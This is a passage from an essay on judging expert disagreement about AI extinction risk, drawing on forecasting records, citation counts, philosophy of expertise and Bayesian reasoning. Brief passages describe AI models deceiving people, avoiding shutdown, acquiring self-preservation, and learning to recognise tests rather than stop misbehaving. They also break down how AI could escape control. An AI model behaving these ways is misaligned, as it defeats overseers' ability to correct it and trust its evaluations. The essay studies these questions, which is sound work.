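| Elon Musk (xAI), December 2024 | AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, "increasingly likely" | Wrong |
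| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | A year left |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AGI probably during Donald Trump's second term | Two years left |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), August 2025 | Something like AGI in five to ten years, perhaps nearer five | More than three years left |

Barfield reported for the news agency AFP, in *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI*, that many researchers regarded such claims as marketing. Company leaders have products to sell and money to raise. Amodei also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, which one member of the panel called "a fantastic dud". But on mathematics, the company leaders' forecasts were closer than the panel's to what happened. In March 2025 Anthropic said it expected systems by 2027 that could match Nobel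 Prize winners in most fields, including mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is well beyond what most prize-winning mathematicians achieve, though Anthropic's forecast covered most fields, not only mathematics.

People who built deep learning have made confident mistakes in both directions. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and an expert on neural networks has no special knowledge of how much of their work that takes up.

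Hinton also misjudged progress in his own field. He said in 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. LeCun was too pessimistic about language models. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. ChatGPT could answer questions like that by the end of the year.

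On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who answered Sutton's essay, published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to mark them every New Year's Day until 2050. He was reacting to hype, and many of his dates are the earliest at which something could happen. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens sooner, so the list looks good at first. Brooks was right to doubt the car companies that promised self-driving cars for everyone by about 2020, but he was too cautious about taxis. He thought that no driverless service would let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even within one part of a city, before 2032. Waymo was selling rides much like that in Phoenix and San Francisco by 2024.

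Brooks also predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on AI's next big thing after deep learning. In January 2024 he said it was large language models, and admitted that a year earlier he had thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic AI. He was scoring his prediction generously, because large language models are themselves a form of deep learning.

Events have settled one clear disagreement between two people who don't build AI. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver said that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts. Cowen was right within about a year. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson of Metaculus reported a statistical tie between a team of ten professional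 forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, on questions from May to August 2026.

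## How much a researcher's background should count on AI risk

A good record of predicting test scores is weak evidence that someone is right about extinction, so listeners who can't judge the arguments often go by the speaker's background. Two writers did this in 2023 and reached different views. MacDonald, in *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, trusted the most cited researchers and found them unworried. Bowman, in the forum post *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, put more trust in the people who built deep learning, two of whom are very worried.

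### Ranking experts by citations

Ten AI experts had said on the website Metafact whether AI is an existential threat to humanity. MacDonald looked up how often other researchers had cited each of them.

| Expert | Citations | Is AI an existential threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | 15,361 | Extremely unlikely |
| Fahlman | 12,341 | Extremely unlikely |
| Bundy | 10,049 | Unlikely |
| Yampolskiy | 6,279 | Near certain |
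| Chella | 3,840 | Unlikely |
| O'Brien | 2,598 | Unlikely |
| Nye | 1,336 | Likely |
| Pal | 755 | Unlikely |
| Montañez | 402 | Unlikely |
| Hadoux | 246 | Unlikely |

The top three rows fit MacDonald's conclusion that eminent researchers aren't worried, but the rest of the table doesn't. If you pair each of the two worried experts with each of the eight others, the worried one has more citations in eight of the 16 pairs, which is what you would expect if citations were unrelated to worry about AI risk.

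MacDonald then added two people who hadn't answered the question, Yudkowsky with 1,021 citations and LeCun with 293,633. LeCun has more than six times as many citations as the eight sceptics in the table combined. But if people who didn't answer can be added, so can Hinton and Bengio, who both have more citations than LeCun. Most of the people at the top of the ranking would then be worried about AI risk.

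MacDonald also compared the experts by h-index. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. When he posted a summary on a forum, one reader objected that his figures for a typical professor came from medicine. Another said their own h-index was 8 in one database and 20 in another.

The bigger problem is that citations measure how much other researchers used someone's work, whatever it was about. Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon gave Metafact two different reasons for doubting that AI would take over. He wrote that deep learning recognised patterns and didn't do advanced planning, so a takeover was impossible with anything likely in "the next couple of decades". He also argued that AI systems would have no evolved instinct to survive or dominate. MacDonald dates the Metafact question to about 2018, and Fahlman's description of deep learning was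 out of date within a few years, but his point about instincts is still debated. A reader can't tell from a count of 12,341 citations which of the two reasons is still worth considering.

Fahlman belongs partly to both traditions. He worked on representing knowledge, and around 1990 he also helped invent well-known methods for training neural networks.

### Credit for having been right

A friend of Bowman's changed his mind about AI risk after hearing Hinton's warning in May 2023, and Bowman wondered whether the friend was right to. Bowman gives Hinton, Bengio and LeCun credit for working on neural networks for 30 to 40 years, and for choosing that approach when most AI researchers preferred symbolic methods.

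Bowman then qualifies this credit. Only one big paper had come from any of the three in the previous five years, so the people building current models knew more about the details. The three also hadn't foreseen the recent pace of progress. Bowman also thinks they backed neural networks partly because the networks resembled the brain, when they probably work for reasons that have little to do with biology. A reader replied that the pioneers had copied the brain because it is so capable, and had ended up with something capable. This is a fair defence of their hunch about methods, but it doesn't give them a theory of what those methods will lead to.

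Bowman would give the pioneers more weight than most sources, but give any single expert less weight on AI risk than on most other subjects. The friend had changed his mind too much. Physicists could estimate the power of an atomic bomb before anyone had built one, but Bowman thinks nobody has that kind of expertise about advanced AI.

In a footnote, Bowman suggests discounting the views of Judea Pearl and Melanie Mitchell because their methods got nowhere near what deep learning has done. Mitchell is a computer scientist known for work on genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions by mutation and selection. But Bowman lists Pearl as worried about AI and Mitchell as unworried, so the rule removes one expert from each side.

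Under the rule, one good bet also counts as a sign of general foresight, although the three pioneers who made that bet disagree about the risk. Field reports that LeCun puts the risk at effectively zero.

### Goldman's five tests

Philosophers have studied this problem in general terms. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree without first becoming an expert. He listed five things the novice can check: how the experts argue, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

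A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but Goldman points out that a novice can notice when one expert keeps answering the other's points and gets no reply. This test favours people who know the case against their own view. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, for example, told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI causing extinction. Goldman warns, though, that a quick, polished debater can look better informed than a slower opponent who knows more.

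Credentials don't help much here, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have the same Turing Award.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. His example is a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only astronomers can make that prediction now, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether they were right.

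Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked against the results, but forecasts of extinction mostly can't. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check them, and if it doesn't, we learn very little. Suppose one expert puts the risk over the next ten years at 1% and another puts it at 10%. The first expert gives us a 99% chance of surviving the decade and the second gives us 90%, so surviving it would favour the first expert by a factor of only 1.1.

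### What a second endorsement adds

Counting how many famous people agree can mislead, because, as Goldman argued, a guru with a thousand devoted followers is still only one source. He used probability theory to show when a second opinion adds evidence.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI companies will lose control of their systems if they carry on as they are. The odds are then 1 to 9. Call this claim $H$, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts endorsing it. Your new odds should be

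$$\frac{P(H\mid X,Y)}{P(\neg H\mid X,Y)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid\neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

where $\neg H$ means that the claim is false. If the first expert would endorse the claim 60% of the time when such claims are true and 20% of the time when they are false, the endorsement is worth a factor of 3. The odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. A second expert who is just as reliable and reached the same view independently adds another factor of 3. That makes 9 to 9, or 50%.

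Now suppose the second expert mostly trusts the first. After the first endorses the claim, the second would agree 90% of the time if it is true and 75% of the time if it is false. The second endorsement therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.2, bringing them to 3.6 to 9, or about 29%. Endorsements from followers who would agree just as readily if the claim were false add no evidence, however many there are.

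Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that this principle about followers isn't true in general. One reason is that people can be good at choosing whom to follow. If ten careful scientists each looked for the most reliable authority on a subject and chose the same person, their choices would be evidence that this person is reliable, even if they then repeated everything the authority said. But that evidence is useful only when the listener doesn't already know how reliable the authority is.

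Bengio's agreement with Hinton about AI risk should count for more than a follower's but less than an independent expert's. The two had worked in the same small community for decades, and both went public with their concerns in the spring of 2023 after seeing the same new language models. But LeCun belonged to the same community and saw the same models, and he didn't join them, so agreement in that circle isn't automatic.

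LeCun's denial is evidence too. If he is as reliable as the first expert and always either endorses or denies, he would deny a true claim 40% of the time and a false one 80% of the time, so his denial halves the odds that the claim is true. The 50% then falls to 33%, and the 29% to 17%.

Listeners can easily count disagreement among experts twice. *Experts are highly concerned*, a web page arguing that AI is dangerous, quotes Hinton as putting the risk above 50%, but reports that he lowers his estimate to 10 to 20% because others disagree. Someone who hears the lower figure and reduces it again because of LeCun has given LeCun's opinion too much weight.

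The factor of 3 is invented, and nobody can measure the real one for AI risk. The philosopher Mizrahi argues that an expert's opinion counts as evidence only if experts are significantly more likely to be right than novices. If each of two independent endorsements multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, the same 10% rises to 20%, not 50%.

### When to trust intuition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 article by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Klein had spent his career studying impressive intuitions, such as those of fire commanders, and Kahneman had spent his studying bad ones, but they found that they mostly agreed.

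Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Political forecasters don't meet the first condition. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated specialists predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

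People who train neural networks get plenty of feedback, because they can see within hours or days whether a change reduced the error. An experienced engineer's bad feeling about a training run is therefore probably worth investigating. But no engineer has had this kind of feedback about whether a superhuman system would turn against its makers.

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some tasks in a profession but not others, and they think it is the rule. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid bills and bad at spotting fraud. Hinton's mistake about radiologists fits this pattern, because he knew neural networks much better than he knew radiologists' work.

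They also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. People feel sure when their evidence is consistent, even if there is little of it. Field reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero. Neither man has had the kind of practice that could justify such certainty.

Feedback can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients were about to get typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which gave them the disease. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by training a model until it stops misbehaving in tests. Each pass would seem to confirm that the training had worked, but the model might have learned only to recognise the tests.

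These conditions apply to intuition, not to careful calculation. The physicists who worked on the atomic bomb had no practice with atomic bombs, but they could calculate from a theory that had passed many other tests. Nobody on either side of the argument about AI has a theory that well tested.

### Specialists and neighbours

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish contributory expertise, which is the ability to contribute to a field, from interactional expertise, which is knowing enough to discuss the field seriously with people who contribute to it. They add "referred expertise", which comes from having contributed to a related field and is useful for running large scientific projects.

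Collins and Evans give formal qualifications little weight in judging expertise. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, radioactive rain fell on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. The local sheep farmers knew how the sheep grazed and where the rainwater went, but government scientists were reluctant to listen to them. Collins and Evans count these farmers as experts. They also hold that scientists have nothing special to offer on technical questions outside their own specialism.

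By this standard, an engineer without a doctorate who keeps large training runs going is an expert on training, while a professor who studies planning algorithms may not be. Pearl has referred expertise, since he knows from experience what it takes to make a machine reason. An outside critic can acquire interactional expertise, as AIDS activists in San Francisco did when they learned the language of clinical trials and won a say in them.

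Collins and Evans also point out that people just outside a speciality tend to be more certain about it than the specialists, because they hear a simplified version with most of the doubts removed. This ought to worry computer scientists with firm opinions about AI, and it applies equally to a database professor who is sure that AI is harmless and one who is sure that it will kill us.

Even with time, specialists probably won't settle the question of AI risk in the usual way. Collins and Evans describe a class of problems, including global warming, in which scientists study a single course of events that can't be repeated and that depends partly on what people decide to do. AI risk is similar, because a warning might prevent the disaster it describes and would then look like a false alarm. Collins and Evans argue that in such cases, knowledge of politics and society is part of the technical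 expertise.

### Dividing the claim

The claim that AI will cause a catastrophe by escaping human control is easier to assess in parts, because different people know about different parts.

| Part of the claim | Relevant background | Feedback so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems become capable enough | Training large models, forecasting | Plenty, from test scores and dated predictions |
| Training gives them harmful goals | Experiments on trained networks, theory of agents, psychology | Some, but on weaker systems |
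| People fail to keep control of them | Computer security, safety engineering, checking programs by logic | Some, from break-ins and accidents |
| Institutions fail to respond in time | Politics, law, economics, history | Some, from earlier technologies |

Suppose a sceptic gives these parts probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. The product is 0.3%. Then AI progresses much faster than the sceptic expected, and the sceptic has to raise the first probability from 0.1 to 0.8. If the other numbers stay the same, the product rises to 2.4%.

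The sceptic's record of underrating neural networks should count against their judgement of capability. Correcting that error raises the estimate eightfold, but nothing has shown that the other three numbers were wrong, and the sceptic may know a lot about one of them. The sceptic should still rethink those numbers, because a more capable system is probably harder to control.

Bundy and Fahlman largely doubted how capable AI would become, so later progress in AI has weakened their case. The academic tradition looks more useful on control, because its researchers have long experience of proving that a program does what its designers intended. Few AI researchers of any kind have special knowledge of how governments behave.

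MacDonald's reason for not worrying belongs in the third row. He thinks a hostile AI would fail because the supply chains it would need for materials run through poor countries, some with little internet access. None of his ten experts is an authority on such supply chains, but a shipping manager might be. But an AI with money could pay people to get the materials, as companies do.

### Six researchers

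You can't predict which side someone will take on AI risk, even if you know their research in detail. Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, warns that the basic mistake is giving a machine a fixed objective, because designers will never write down everything people care about. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposed machines that are unsure what people want and have to find out.

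Uncertainty about whether an action will benefit its owner might give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. Say the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets the owner decide, and the owner knows which case it is, the action goes ahead only when it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The argument fails if the robot becomes certain or the owner judges badly. Companies also don't build language models this way. Russell worries that training them to imitate people gives them human aims that nobody chose, such as self-preservation.

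Hinton changed his mind in 2023. According to a comment under Bowman's post, he had been looking for a way to train networks that was closer to how brains learn, and concluded that backpropagation was better. He also points out that copies of a network can learn different things and then share them by averaging their weights. A sentence carries only a little information, while copies of a model with 70 billion weights can share 70 billion numbers. Hinton doubts that people can stay in charge of something much more intelligent than they are. In 2025 he suggested that the best hope was to make AI care about us as a mother cares about her baby.

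Bengio also began warning about AI risk in 2023. He mainly fears systems that pursue their own goals, and he cites experiments in which models deceived people or tried to avoid being shut down. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build what he calls a "Scientist AI". It would estimate how likely claims are to be true, without acting in the world, and could check actions that other systems propose.

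LeCun thinks that language models don't properly understand the physical world and can't plan well, so they won't lead to human-level intelligence. He expects better designs to replace them, with goals and safety limits built in. Like Fahlman, he says that being intelligent doesn't imply wanting to dominate. He also compares AI safety to the safety of jet engines, which engineers gradually made reliable. His point about planning has become weaker as language models have improved. The engine comparison holds only if early failures are small enough to learn from, which Hinton and Bengio doubt.

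Judea Pearl was worried about AI even while he dismissed deep learning as curve fitting. In Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews, Pearl compared building AI to breeding a new species of intelligent animal, tame at first but later acting on its own. So researchers who doubt current methods may still worry about AI in the long run.

Mitchell replied to Russell in a newspaper article in 2019. She doubted that a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still pursue a foolish goal with disastrous results, because she thinks real intelligence includes understanding what people want. Yudkowsky's defenders would answer that a machine can understand what people want without caring about it. Mitchell has also argued that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing.

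Russell, Hinton and Bengio signed the May 2023 statement that Field quotes, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". In October 2025 they also signed a call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Russell comes from a different tradition than Hinton and Bengio. LeCun comes from the same tradition as Hinton and Bengio but rejects the conclusion that all three reached.

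### Money and access

People at the leading companies have seen unreleased models and failed training runs that outsiders haven't. Their salaries and shares also depend on those companies doing well. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may arise because companies fund studies of their more promising drugs, but the gap is very large.

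A statement can also be more convincing because it goes against the speaker's interests. Suppose, to use invented figures, that company employees would call their safety methods adequate 95% of the time if they were and 80% of the time if they weren't. Their reassurance should then raise the odds that the methods are adequate by a factor of about 1.2. But they would call the methods inadequate 20% of the time if they were and only 5% of the time if they weren't, so that admission should raise the odds that the methods are inadequate by a factor of 4. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, which makes it harder to dismiss what he said as marketing.

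*Experts are highly concerned* goes further and argues that companies rarely gain by saying that their own products could do huge harm, so their leaders must mean it. This is partly right, but leaders who warn that AI could be powerful enough to end the world are also telling investors that it is powerful. They can easily go on to argue that a careful company, such as their own, should build it first. Leaders deserve more trust when they admit the danger than when they claim to have it under control.

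Academics usually have less money at stake, but they have interests too. Some get grants or chips from AI companies or hope to work for one, and most would like their life's work to be a good thing. Bengio has said that this wish made it hard for him to accept the danger. Researchers at safety organisations often depend on funders who already believe that AI is dangerous. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and now has his own company, built around his preferred alternative to language models.

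An independent observer's judgment is also worth less if the observer lacks access to the details. In 1984, the British electricity board crashed a train into a flask built to carry nuclear waste, in front of television cameras, and the flask survived. Collins and Evans explain that the organisers had taken the wheels off the wagon carrying the flask and removed the track beyond it, which most viewers couldn't know. Either might have made the crash worse if left in place. That December, American agencies crashed an airliner to test a safer fuel. The plane burned spectacularly, and newspapers called the fuel a failure, although specialists thought some passengers could have escaped.

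A professor who watches a company's demonstration of a safe AI model, or a campaigner's demonstration of a dangerous one, may be in much the same position as a lay viewer. A specialist who can inspect the whole set-up and has no stake in the result is a better judge. Few such specialists exist, because companies decide who gets access.

### "Only the arguments matter"

Many people dislike weighing researchers' backgrounds at all. They say an argument is good or bad whoever makes it, so we should discuss Hinton's reasons instead of his career.

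An expert's agreement shouldn't affect a reader who can follow the whole argument. Rosenblatt's theorem about perceptrons takes a few lines to prove, and a reader who has checked them gains nothing from learning that Rosenblatt believed it. In the formula for endorsements, the expert's agreement then counts as a factor of 1.

Readers without technical training can sometimes judge arguments about AI risk for themselves. Yampolskiy's answer on Metafact included a proof that nobody can fully control an AI by giving it orders, because an AI told to disobey breaks the order whether it obeys or not. But this shows only that some orders contradict themselves. The same is true of orders to soldiers, and armies still control soldiers fairly well. Wang's reassurance was that an AI can't alter the operating system that restrains it. A reader who can't program can still ask what happens if that software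 has a bug. Neither argument settles the question, although Yampolskiy and Wang are the most cited experts on their respective sides of MacDonald's table.

Most of the important steps are harder to check. Finding out whether a trained network would disable its off switch, for example, takes experiments that few people can run or even interpret. The 2024 paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to decide between experts: judging the issue or judging the people. It calls judging the issue extremely unpromising for a novice, because the novice lacks the experts' training.

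Errors also compound across the steps of an argument. Someone who has an 80% chance of judging each of four steps correctly, independently, will get all four right only 41% of the time, and a persuasive speaker can make a weak step feel strong. Readers can reduce this problem by judging the steps they understand and relying on other people for the rest. To decide whom to rely on, they need to know who has worked on each question and whether that person would have noticed being wrong.
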